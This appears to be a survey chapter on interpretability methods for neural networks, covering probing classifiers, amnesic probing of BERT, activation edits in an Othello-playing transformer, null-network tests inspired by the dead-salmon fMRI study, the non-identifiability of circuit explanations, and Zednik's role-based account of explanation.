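Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a task for which a chosen property was useless, then checked whether a classifier could still find the property. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They kept only the 69,652 of 392,702 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied in this set, so it could not help the network choose an answer. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on an equally large sample with mixed tenses.

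A classifier then predicted the tense of new sentences from the vectors the networks computed for them. For one recurrent network, the classifier's accuracy was 82.9% when the network had been trained on mixed tenses and 82.8% when it had been trained on the past tense alone. Guessing would give 50%. Ravichander and colleagues repeated the experiment with other networks and with the grammatical number of subjects and objects. Accuracy never differed by more than three percentage points between the two kinds of training.

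Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the same recurrent design on the full collection with random word vectors, the classifier's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But even with random vectors, tense was almost as decodable after training on the past tense alone (63.1%) as after training on mixed tenses (63.8%).

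In an artificial version of the task, a network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter c into half the strings at random, where it had no bearing on the answer. A classifier could still tell much better than chance whether a string contained a c, though less well if the network had few hidden units. This is probably because training does not penalise a network with spare units for keeping information it does not need.

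These experiments show that a property can be decodable when the task does not require it. They do not quite show that the networks did not use the property, because tense could affect a network's answers without improving them. Researchers have to change the activations to find out whether it does.

### Removing a property from the activations

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed a property from a network's activations and measured how the output changed. They studied BERT, a transformer from 2018 that predicts words from the context on both sides. Their procedure works as follows:

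1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Remove the directions that this classifier uses, so that its weighted sums are zero for every input.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until no classifier does noticeably better than always guessing the most common value.

The repetition is necessary because a classifier may read the same property along several directions. If researchers remove only one direction and the output stays the same, the network may be relying on the others. *Refit the Probe* makes this point in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test".

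Removing many directions can damage a network regardless of what information they contain, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. As a second control, they restored the property by adding its correct value to the remaining activations and retraining the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of this one property is enough to explain the damage.

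The table gives the share of words BERT predicted correctly when those words were visible in its input. The intact model scored 94%.

| Property | Classifier's accuracy (most common value) | Property removed | Random directions removed | Property given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Part of speech, in 12 classes | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
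| Type of name, such as person or place | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

BERT's final prediction clearly depends on part of speech. Phrase boundaries are almost as easy to decode, but removing this information does not make the prediction worse. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer use them at the end.

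Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical relations are important, but the table gives weaker evidence for this. BERT has 768 activations for each word in a layer, and the procedure removed 738 directions. Removing 738 random directions lowered accuracy to 12.3%, so most of the loss came from the number of directions removed. When they hid the words to be predicted, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 4.7% whether they removed grammatical relations or random directions.

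The evidence that BERT uses part of speech is much better, partly because of how its errors changed. With the words hidden, removing part of speech reduced accuracy for conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3%, but for nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. Elazar and colleagues also looked at 12,700 places where the right answer was a determiner, a conjunction or a punctuation mark. BERT predicted a noun or verb in 200 of them before the removal and in 3,982 afterwards. In one case "and" became "rotate". This is the kind of mistake to expect from a network without information about part of speech.

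In the small network, removal can take away more than the intended property. Removing h3 leaves all four outputs unchanged, which correctly indicates that the network does not use this copy of x1. But the procedure would continue, because a new classifier could still predict x1 for three of the four inputs by checking whether h1, which counts the inputs that are on, is above 1.5. If the procedure then removes h1 as well, the outputs change from 0, 1, 1, 0 to 0, 0, 0, −2, and a researcher might conclude that the network relies on its record of x1.

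Supplying x1 to the output layer again would reveal the mistake. With h1 and h3 removed, the inputs (0,0) and (0,1) have the same values of h2 and x1 but require different outputs. Retraining the output layer can't fix this, so the procedure must have destroyed information other than x1.

The procedure can also remove too little, since it eliminates only what a linear classifier can find. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words visible to the model, classifiers on later layers could still predict part of speech, with accuracy only about 6 to 13 percentage points lower than usual. The later layers presumably rebuilt the information from traces a linear classifier had missed.

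### Correcting a language model's grammar

Researchers can also use a classifier to change the property's value in the network and then check for a specific change in the output. *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli et al., 2018) did this for subject-verb agreement in a recurrent language model. In "The dog near the houses barks", the verb is singular because "dog" is singular, but the plural noun in between can lead a model to prefer "bark".

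Giulianelli and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from the model's activations whether the verb should be singular or plural. In sentences where the model later preferred the wrong verb, the classifiers were less accurate from the subject onwards, even before the misleading noun appeared. This suggested that the model had stored the subject's number badly at the outset. The researchers therefore stopped the model just after the subject and used the gradient of the classifier's error to shift the activations slightly so that the error decreased. They then let the model read the rest of the sentence.

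After this correction, the model preferred the right verb in 85.4% of 41 ordinary sentences, up from 78.1%, a gain of only three sentences. The result is firmer for 369 nonsense sentences with the same grammar but random words, where accuracy rose from 70.7% to 75.6%, or by 18 sentences. The correction barely affected the probabilities of other words, so it did not improve agreement by disrupting the model in general.

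The researchers supplied the correct number for every sentence, so the experiment tested cause and effect and did not give the model a way to correct itself. It shows that the activations the classifier reads can influence the choice of verb several words later.

### A language model that learned a board game

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested a more complicated kind of information in *Emergent World Representations*. They trained a transformer on 20 million games of Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-tile board and flip any of the opponent's discs they enclose. The games consisted of random legal moves, and the model received them only as lists of moves such as "A4", without the rules or a picture of the board. After training, its most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

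To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another model on games that left out one of the four possible opening moves. On games that began with that move, the model's error rate was only 0.02%.

They then trained classifiers to predict from the activations whether each tile was empty, black or white. Linear classifiers were wrong at least 20% of the time. Classifiers with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time in the best layer, compared with about 26% when the activations came from an untrained model.

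To find out whether the model used this information, they chose a tile and changed its colour in the activations. Let x be the activations, L the classifier's error when the altered board counts as correct, and α the size of the step. Each step of the edit is

x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x

Li and colleagues kept the classifier's weights fixed and changed the network's activations until the classifier predicted the altered board. If N moves are legal on that board, the model's N most probable moves should be those N. They counted illegal moves among the model's N and legal moves missing from them as errors. The edit reduced the average from 2.68 errors per position to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can produce, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so the edited model was not just recalling positions from its training games.

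Changing a single layer was not enough. In one example, the next layer restored the original colour, probably because it still had access to unedited activations from earlier moves. Li and colleagues therefore edited every layer from the fourth onwards. They also used such edits to draw a heatmap of the board, scoring each tile by how much a move's probability dropped when they changed that tile.

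Li and colleagues concluded that the model stored the board in a nonlinear form because linear classifiers had done badly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, reached a different conclusion after training a linear classifier to predict whether a disc belonged to the current player or the opponent. Its best accuracy was 99.6%, compared with 75.0% for the linear classifier that predicted whether a disc was black or white.

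The XOR problem explains why Li and colleagues' nonlinear classifiers succeeded where the linear ones did poorly. The current player is black on odd moves and white on even ones, so a disc is black if it belongs to the current player on an odd move or to the opponent on an even move. Working out the colour from whose disc it is and whether the move is odd means computing the negation of XOR, which a classifier with a hidden layer can do but a weighted sum cannot. The linear classifiers' poor results therefore did not mean that the model lacked a simple record of the board.

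The new variable also made the edits simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the classifier's direction for "current player's disc", "opponent's disc" or "empty" to the activations in each layer. Changing a disc's owner this way left 0.10 errors per position, about as few as the earlier method. Erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the earlier method.

### What a successful edit establishes

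In both the grammar and the board-game experiments, the edits changed the output to match the edited information. This is much stronger evidence of use than a classifier's accuracy. But it shows only that the edited activations can control the output, and the network may normally produce the same output in another way.

Nanda and colleagues found signs of this in the Othello model. They compared the first layer from which their classifiers could read the whole board with the first layer from which the model's output layer gave only legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves often appeared in the earlier layer, and this became more common towards the end. In those cases the model cannot have worked out its moves from the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when a larger share of the empty tiles are legal moves.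 Yet editing the model's representation of the board still worked in end games, leaving only 0.112 errors per position. That representation could therefore control the moves even where the model seemed to have another way to find them.

An edit can also work for a reason unrelated to the information the classifier was trained to predict. In the small network, suppose a classifier predicts that x1 is on whenever 0.5·h1 + 0.5·h3 is above 0.75. It is right for all four input combinations. To make the classifier predict that x1 is on at (0,0), a researcher could raise h1 and h3 from 0 to 1. The output then rises from 0 to 1, as it would if x1 were on. But h3 contributes nothing to the rise, which comes entirely from h1, and h1 holds only the number of inputs that are on.

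The same edit fails at (0,1). Raising h1 and h3 by 1 makes h1 = 2 but leaves h2 at 0, so the output is 2, whereas the real output for (1,1) is 0. A researcher who tried the edit on only the first input would miss this.

Other edits work through a pathway that ordinary inputs don't activate. Makelov and colleagues give the example of a unit that strongly affects the output but is always zero in normal use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also describes the opposite error, in which removing information the network uses doesn't change the output because a second pathway, such as another snow detector, compensates.

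### When information counts as a representation

In *Operationalising representation in natural language processing* (2023), the philosopher Harding proposed three criteria for saying that part of a network represents a property, and connected them to experiments with classifiers.

- Information: the activations carry information about the property. A classifier can test this.
- Use: the network uses that information to perform its task. Removal experiments can test this.
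- Misrepresentation: the activations can be wrong about the property, and the network then behaves as if the property had the wrong value. Edits can test this.

The third criterion reflects the idea that a representation can be mistaken, as a map can show a street that does not exist. By these criteria, h3 carries information about x1 but does not represent it, because the network does not use that information. The Othello model's record of the board is a much better candidate for a representation. After an edit makes the record wrong about a tile, the model chooses moves that would be legal if the record were right.

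Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defends a similar account. He holds that an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. He considers these conditions sufficient but takes no position on whether they are all necessary.

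The first condition is easy to meet. Yetman measures information as mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about X, in bits, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. If the four inputs to the small network are equally likely, h3 carries the full 1 bit of information about x1. Even h1 and h2 together carry 0.5 bits, because they determine x1 half the time. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it. The map represents the streets but not the ink, because someone navigating with it does nothing that depends on the ink.

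Yetman also argues against philosophers who tie representation to success. He imagines someone who reads the map with the compass reversed and reliably goes the wrong way, but is still using the map. This raises a problem for tests that remove information to see whether a network uses it, because a network could likewise use information in a way that makes its answers worse. Removing the information would then raise the network's accuracy, and a researcher who looked only for a drop would wrongly conclude that the network had not used it.

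When Elazar and colleagues removed information about where phrases start, BERT's accuracy rose slightly, from 94.0% to 94.2%. But they also measured how far BERT's probabilities for all words shifted, whether for better or worse. The shift was tiny and no larger than when they removed random directions, so BERT probably made little use of this information in its final step. Measuring any change in the output, not only a loss of accuracy, largely answers the objection.

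### Truthfulness classifiers for large language models

Researchers want to know whether a large language model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones, because a model may write something false even when its activations carry the correct information. To test this, they train a diagnostic classifier, called a truthfulness classifier, on the model's activations for statements that people have labelled true or false. High accuracy shows that the labels can be decoded from the activations, but the classifier may have learned to detect something that only correlates with truth.

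Suppose the training statements include "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan". A classifier could get both right by reading how strongly the model associates the two place names. It would then probably be wrong about "Paris is not in Japan", which is true although the association is weak. Testing the classifier on negated statements would reveal this problem, which more statements of the original kind would miss. Testing it in other languages is also useful, since the "living room" feature of a sparse autoencoder failed on French text.

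An ordinary control task would not reveal the problem either. Its random labels are unrelated to both truth and association, so a classifier that reads only association would do well on the real labels and badly on the random ones. It would therefore be highly selective, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, takes high selectivity to mean that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

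A better control keeps the suspected shortcut intact and randomises everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control for classifiers that predict task success from the activations of two language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Success rates differ by position, so a classifier could do well just by recognising the activations' position. The control shuffles labels only among activations from the same position, so each position keeps its success rate but the activations no longer indicate which individual cases succeed.

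All 50 classifiers in the main experiments did better than their controls. The average advantage was 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifiers therefore detected more than position. A similar control for truthfulness classifiers could shuffle the labels among statements whose words are about equally strongly associated with each other.

A classifier that passed this test and also worked on negated and translated statements would be good evidence that truth can be decoded from the model's activations. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers would still have to edit the information in the activations and check whether the model's later answers change as if the statement's truth value had changed.

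## Whether the results single out one explanation

When an edit changes a model's answers as an explanation predicted, the result supports that explanation, but a different one may predict the same change. Méloux, Dirupo, Portet and Peyrard think this problem is widespread. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (first released in December 2025 and since revised), they point to heatmaps that barely change when the weights are randomized, classifiers that find information a task never required, and sparse autoencoders that produce readable features from untrained transformers. They argue that many such failures occur because the evidence does not determine the explanation.

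### A salmon in a brain scanner

The title refers to an experiment with functional MRI, which divides the brain into thousands of small blocks called voxels and records a signal related to blood oxygen in each. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They tested every voxel for a difference in signal between the photographs and the rest periods. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed the common threshold of p < 0.001, and several of these formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

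A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. With 8,064 tests and a threshold of 0.001, chance alone should produce about eight false positives. Sixteen is not very surprising either, because neighbouring voxels tend to vary together, so false positives come in clumps. When Bennett and colleagues applied two standard corrections for the number of tests, no voxel remained significant, even at a relaxed threshold of 0.25. In the journal version, they reported that only 193 of 260 comparable studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had used such a correction.

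### Sentiment in an untrained BERT

Méloux, Dirupo, Portet and Peyrard ran a similar experiment on a copy of BERT whose weights were all random, using 300 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. They averaged the activations over each sentence and found that several principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, correlated with the labels. A simple classifier also predicted the labels better than chance on sentences left out of its training data.

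The two findings may have different causes. When many components are checked without correcting for their number, some will correlate with the labels by chance, as happened with the salmon's voxels. Testing on new sentences makes a chance result much less likely. The classifier probably succeeded because even a random network represents each word consistently, so its representations of sentences that contain "terrible" differ systematically from its representations of those that do not. Sentiment may therefore have been decodable from the network, whereas the salmon's brain contained no information about the photographs. It would still be a mistake to infer that the network had learned to recognise sentiment.

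### Testing against null networks

To guard against this mistake, researchers can compare the trained network with null networks, which lack the mechanism they are looking for. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out a general test:

1. Choose a score for the explanation, such as a diagnostic classifier's accuracy on new data.
2. Build B null networks that keep the architecture but lack the mechanism, for example by giving them random weights.
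3. Apply the whole method to the trained network and to every null network. For a diagnostic classifier, this means fitting a new classifier each time.
4. Count the null networks that score at least as high as the trained one, and compute

p = (1 + that count) / (B + 1)

The four researchers tried this with 20 null networks per task. On 1,000 film-review sentences, classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but they did not do significantly better than on the null networks at any layer. When the classifiers predicted parts of speech, their advantage over the null networks remained significant only in BERT's middle layers, and it was much smaller than their advantage over always guessing the most common tag.

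With only 20 null networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a trained network passes at the 5% level only if it beats all 20. If one null network matches it, p rises to about 0.095. The sentiment result is therefore weak evidence that training added nothing, especially since the advantage over the null networks tended to grow in later layers. Testing many layers also raises the multiple-comparisons problem from the salmon study. The simplest correction for BERT's 12 layers divides the 5% threshold by 12, and meeting that stricter threshold would require at least 239 null networks.

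The choice of null network determines what the test can show. In another experiment, the four researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations that Pythia-160M, a small language model, computes for their names. The null networks kept the trained word embeddings but had random weights in the later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 12% of the variation in location, while the last layer of the null networks explained about 38%. The trained model explained more, and by its final layers it was about 25 standard deviations above the null networks. Because the null networks kept the embeddings, this comparison shows what the trained layers added. If the embeddings had been random too, the comparison would have attributed geographic information already in the trained embeddings to the later layers.

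Another option is to rotate a layer's activations at random. This null suits claims about individual units, which is why rotating AlexNet's units was informative. It would be useless for a linear classifier, which can extract the same information before and after the rotation.

### Four ways for an explanation to fail

A null network shows whether a method finds more in a trained network than in an untrained one, but two rival explanations can both pass. To describe this problem, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simpler stand-in for the network that answers questions about it. Three choices define an explanatory task: the questions, the kinds of explanation allowed, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation e is

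L(e) = average over the questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

With a diagnostic classifier, for instance, each question is which value of the chosen variable goes with a given set of activations. The allowed explanations may be all weighted sums, and the error D may be the number of wrong predictions. The task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest error, ignoring differences between explanations that the researcher declared unimportant.

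The paper distinguishes four failures:

- Estimation error comes from having limited data. A diagnostic classifier with no real skill, tested on 300 sentences with two equally common labels, will score anywhere from about 44% to 56% in 95% of samples.
- Misspecification means that no allowed explanation is adequate. Heatmaps, for example, have no way to express how inputs work together in x1 · x2.
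- Non-identifiability means that several allowed explanations do equally well. The picture of (1,1), for example, fits both a unit that works like h1 and one that works like h2.
- A mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made can remain when everything else is right. One example is to treat a diagnostic classifier's accuracy as proof that the network uses the information.

More data reduces estimation error but leaves the other three as they are.

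### Two procedures that fit the same network

Non-identifiability can arise through underspecification, when several explanations fit the same observations. For example, there are at least two ways to compute XOR. The cancelling procedure checks whether at least one input is on and whether both are, and returns true if the first holds but not the second. The either-or procedure checks whether only x1 is on and whether only x2 is on, and returns true if either holds.

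The outputs cannot show which procedure the small XOR network follows. Diagnostic classifiers do not help either, because a weighted sum of the hidden units can reproduce every step of both:

| Step | Weighted sum | (0,0) | (1,0) | (0,1) | (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one on | h1 − 2·h2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both on | 2·h2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Only x1 on | h3 − 2·h2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
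| Only x2 on | h1 − h3 − 2·h2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Researchers often go further and use interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, replace the value of one step with its value from another input, and check whether the output matches what the procedure predicts. The share of matches is called interchange-intervention accuracy.

Suppose the input is (0,0), and a researcher gives the step "only x1 on" the value 1, which it has at (1,0), while keeping h2 and "only x2 on" at 0. Then h1 and h3 both become 1, and the output rises to 1, as the either-or procedure predicts. Its predictions also hold for all other swaps, as long as any output above 0.5 counts as yes, because y is the sum of "only x1 on" and "only x2 on". But y is also "at least one on" minus "both on", so the cancelling procedure correctly predicts the results of all its swaps too, and both procedures have an accuracy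 of 100%.

The result of removing h3 is evidence for the cancelling procedure. Without h3, the hidden layer can no longer record which input is on, but the outputs stay the same, so the network does not need the steps of the either-or procedure.

### Two pathways that are each sufficient

Overdetermination means that a network has several pathways that could each produce the behaviour alone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which two units, a and b, both copy an input x, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. One explanation is that the output comes from a alone. To test this, a researcher removes b and checks whether the network still behaves the same.

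| Network | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 0, a forced to 1 | x = 0, b forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with a and b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The three rows agree on ordinary inputs, so the evidence fits "a alone", "b alone" and "both" equally well. The paper recommends reporting that all three fit instead of picking one. Forcing each unit to 1 rules out the two single-unit explanations. Additional questions can only shrink the set of explanations that predict every answer correctly.

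### Tens of thousands of explanations for XOR

Three of the four researchers had already counted such explanations in real trained networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to try every circuit, meaning every part of it that connects inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that could each compute XOR perfectly without the rest of the network.

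They then looked for ways to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations and those of the units feeding it. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 536 each. They also worked in the opposite direction, taking two procedures for computing XOR and searching for units that could carry out their steps. They found 159 placements of these steps that scored perfectly under interchange interventions, including some for each procedure.

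As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

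These totals overstate the disagreement because they treat explanations as incompatible even when they differ only in which units carry out the same procedure. In the small XOR network, for instance, h1 and h2 form a perfect circuit, and adding h3 gives a second one that works the same way. But many of the interpretations assign different gates to the same units, and these do conflict. Méloux and colleagues tested only very small networks and assumed that each explanation is a circuit of logic gates. They accept that large language models might behave differently, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

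### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

In the small network, the steps of both procedures were weighted sums of units. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens if researchers allow more complicated functions. It studies causal abstraction, which tests whether interventions on a network have the same effects as interventions on a simpler algorithm. An alignment map converts a layer's activations into new variables. The researcher swaps some of these, and the inverse map converts the result back into activations.

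Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm if the alignment map can be any reversible function. One assumption is input-injectivity, which roughly means that different inputs produce different hidden activations. The small network's hidden layer meets this condition only because of h3, which is also why the either-or procedure fits. Another is output-surjectivity, which roughly means that for each possible output, some setting of the hidden activations produces it. The formal definition also requires the network and the algorithm to give the same outputs for the inputs under study.

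An explanation can fit a network perfectly even when the network cannot do the task. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a ring to", which the model should continue with "Anna". With nonlinear alignment maps, they reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on randomly initialised language models. The map probably computes much of the answer itself, like a diagnostic classifier large enough to memorise its labels.

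The theorem does not apply if researchers allow only linear maps, but then they have to assume that the network stores its information linearly. That assumption may be false, and whether it is true is part of what they want to find out. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They also found that the map needed for a perfect fit became simpler as training progressed. This suggests that null networks would be better used to compare the simplest map that fits the trained network with the simplest maps that fit the random ones.

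### What could decide between the candidates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that identifiability depends on the whole task. If two explanations answer all the chosen questions equally well, a more accurate method with the same questions cannot separate them. This is right, but what researchers call a better method is often a new experiment that adds questions, as removing h3 and forcing a to 1 both did. Hoping that better methods will single out one explanation is therefore reasonable for someone planning new interventions, but much less so for someone who only plans to collect more of the same data.

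Others believe that a network runs one true algorithm, which sufficiently rich experiments will find. The paper rejects the idea of a single correct explanation, because different purposes call for different descriptions. Everyone agrees that a network carries out one definite sequence of additions and multiplications, but they disagree about whether only one shorter description of it is correct. The two small examples partly support the belief in one true algorithm, since one more experiment eliminated the competing explanations. But in both examples, it was obvious which units to test. The paper acknowledges that finding the right interventions is an open problem in large networks, where a second pathway may matter only in some contexts.

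A third proposal is to choose between explanations by their virtues, such as simplicity. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) collect criteria from four accounts of explanation in the philosophy of science and use them to assess methods such as sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis. They find that current methods often neglect simplicity, unification and general laws. In the two-pathway example, however, simplicity cannot decide between "a alone" and "b alone", and neither can any other preference that treats the two units alike. A rule that favours the smallest circuit would also reject "both", the only explanation consistent with the forcing experiments. Méloux and colleagues likewise doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to dismiss a completely different explanation. Virtues are better used to decide which explanation to test first.

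Finally, some researchers consider usefulness the only test. According to Méloux and colleagues, when Makelov and colleagues objected to explanations that rely on pathways a network does not normally use, Wu and colleagues replied in part that such explanations still support prediction and control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* largely shares this view, but adds that once someone has fixed the questions, it is a matter of fact which explanation answers them best. This matters because explanations that are equally useful for one purpose may not be equally useful for another. Both XOR procedures predict the result of every swap, but an engineer who wants to shrink the network would keep h3 under the either-or account and could safely delete it under the cancelling one.

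## Which of the four questions each method answers

An engineer who wants to shrink a network may need a different explanation of it from a researcher who wants to predict its behaviour. Zednik builds his assessment of the three methods on differences of this kind. His argument runs as follows:

1. A system is opaque to a person who does not know the elements that would explain its behaviour.
2. Which elements a person needs to know depends on their role, that is, on what they have to do with the system.
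3. People in a given role typically ask only some of four questions, about what the system does, why, how and where.
4. A method explains a system to a person if it lets that person answer their own question.

He concludes that there are "many Black Box Problems" instead of one, and that researchers can already solve some of them.

### Six roles around a loan program

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argued that people should ask to whom a system is interpretable, not whether it is. They distinguished six roles, which Zednik applies to a program that estimates the risk of lending to an applicant.

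| Role | In the loan example | What this person needs to know | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator | Engineer who builds or maintains the program | Which internal variables lead from the input to the output | How, sometimes where |
| Operator | Bank teller who enters the data | Whether to type a date of birth as YYYYMMDD or DDMMYYYY | What |
| Executor | Back-office employee who decides on the loan | Whether an output of 0.794 means a high risk | Why |
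| Decision-subject | The applicant | Which factors led to the decision | Why |
| Data-subject | Earlier applicant whose records trained the program | Which of their personal data the training records contain | Why |
| Examiner | Regulator or lawyer | Whether the program links a foreign birthplace to high risk | Why |

One person can have several roles. The user of a route-planning app is operator, executor and decision-subject at once. Tomsett and colleagues disagreed among themselves about who the executor is when a program advises a doctor, because the doctor chooses which treatments to offer but the patient usually makes the final decision. People in different roles can also have conflicting interests. An applicant who understands the loan program well could game it, which gives the lender a reason to reveal less.

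### Marr's levels, and a match with the world

Zednik takes the four questions from Marr, who used a supermarket cash register as one example of his levels of analysis. A 2024 review by He, Achterberg and colleagues applies the levels to neural networks and describes the register at each one. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it represents numbers in some notation, such as decimal or binary, and follows a procedure, such as adding the last digits first and carrying. At the implementational level, gears or silicon circuits carry out the procedure. Different procedures can therefore produce the same sum, and each can run on different machines.

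To separate what-questions from why-questions, Zednik uses a reading of Marr that the philosopher Oron Shagrir published in 2010. Let f be the system's mapping from input states to output states, and let f′ be a regularity in the world, such as the relation between people's finances and whether they repay. A what-question asks for f. To answer a why-question, one has to find f′ and show that f corresponds to it. If c(s) is the input that encodes a situation s, and d(o) is the output that encodes an outcome o, the two correspond when

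f(c(s)) = d(f′(s))

for the situations in question. In words, encoding a situation and running the system gives the same result as letting the world produce the outcome and encoding that.

The small network and the staircase lamp meet this condition for all four combinations of switch positions. If an electrician rewires the lamp so that it is on when both switches are up or both are down, the network's weights and its mapping f stay the same, but the network no longer corresponds to the lamp, and the old answer to the why-question no longer holds. This is why Zednik says that many people who want to open a black box should look at the environment instead of the machinery inside the box.

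The environment may be the one in which the system learned or the one in which people use it, and the two can differ. The horse classifier relied on copyright tags, which were correlated with horses in its training photographs but are not in general. An answer to a why-question is incomplete unless it specifies which collection of cases it covers.

### Where roles and questions come apart

The argument is weakest where it pairs roles with questions. Zednik assigns loan applicants why-questions, partly on legal grounds. The European Union's data protection regulation may entitle people to know which factors counted against them, though lawyers dispute this, while the internal workings belong to the company. But according to Tomsett and colleagues, an applicant may want to know how to change their behaviour to lower their risk score. Answering that requires the mapping f near this applicant's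 data, which makes it a what-question. The impossibility theorem for heatmaps applies to this kind of question, so relevance scores could mislead the applicant about what a higher income would do.

Data-subjects may ask something that none of the four questions covers. Tomsett and colleagues point out that people may want to know what happens if they have their records deleted. A neural network's weights stay the same until someone retrains it, whereas a nearest-neighbour model changes at once because it compares each new case directly with stored ones. The answer depends on how the system came to be as it is. They suggest supplementing Marr's framework with the biologist Niko Tinbergen's four questions about animal behaviour, one of which concerns development over an individual's lifetime. For a network, that would include its training data and training procedure.

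Zednik is inconsistent about which question examiners ask. In the body of his paper they ask why, but in the conclusion he groups them with creators, who ask how. Examiners can have reason to ask either. Suppose a loan program never receives an applicant's birthplace but works out a close substitute from the home address and other data. A heatmap could at best mark the address. A regulator would have to examine the program's internal states to find the substitute, for instance by training a diagnostic classifier for birthplace and then editing the activations.

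*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) argues that role-based frameworks in general are too coarse, treat roles as fairly static, and conflate expertise with need. Creators are usually the experts and need detailed tools for debugging, but an auditor with much less expertise might want the same detail. Zednik acknowledges in a footnote that two people in the same role may need different explanations, but does not pursue the point.

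These objections have little effect on his assessment of the methods, because a heatmap's ability to answer a what-question does not depend on whether a teller or a regulator asks it. One can drop the fixed pairing of people with questions, ask each person what they want to know, and keep the rest of the argument.

### The verdicts and the later evidence

Zednik thinks heatmaps give detailed answers to what-questions, because they identify the elements of the input that matter most. If the loan program reports an implausibly high risk, a teller can check the high-scoring entries first. A wrongly formatted date of birth with a high score is a more likely cause than a misspelt surname with a low score. Engineers could use heatmaps to find pixels the system doesn't need, and hackers could use them to choose which pixels to alter.

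In his view, heatmaps also answer why-questions if the highlighted elements together look like something a person recognises. Otherwise, he suggests replacing f near the input with something simpler, such as the weighted sum that LIME fits or a short set of rules. He adds that such approximations may misrepresent the system.

The table compares his verdicts with the experiments described in the earlier sections.

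| Method and question | Zednik's verdict | What the evidence now supports |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, what | A detailed answer | Scores for one input, whose meaning depends on the method. They do not determine f, since different networks can have the same scores. |
| Heatmap, why | An answer if the marked region is recognisable | A hypothesis about the feature, which needs edited inputs and a check of the data |
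| Feature detector, how | An answer if a few units carry the feature and affect the output | One step of the process, if ablation confirms it. Pictures of a unit are poor evidence, and many features are spread over many units. |
| Feature detector, where | Sometimes an answer, if dedicated hardware carries the units | A position in the network. The ablations changed activations in software and did not locate anything in hardware. |
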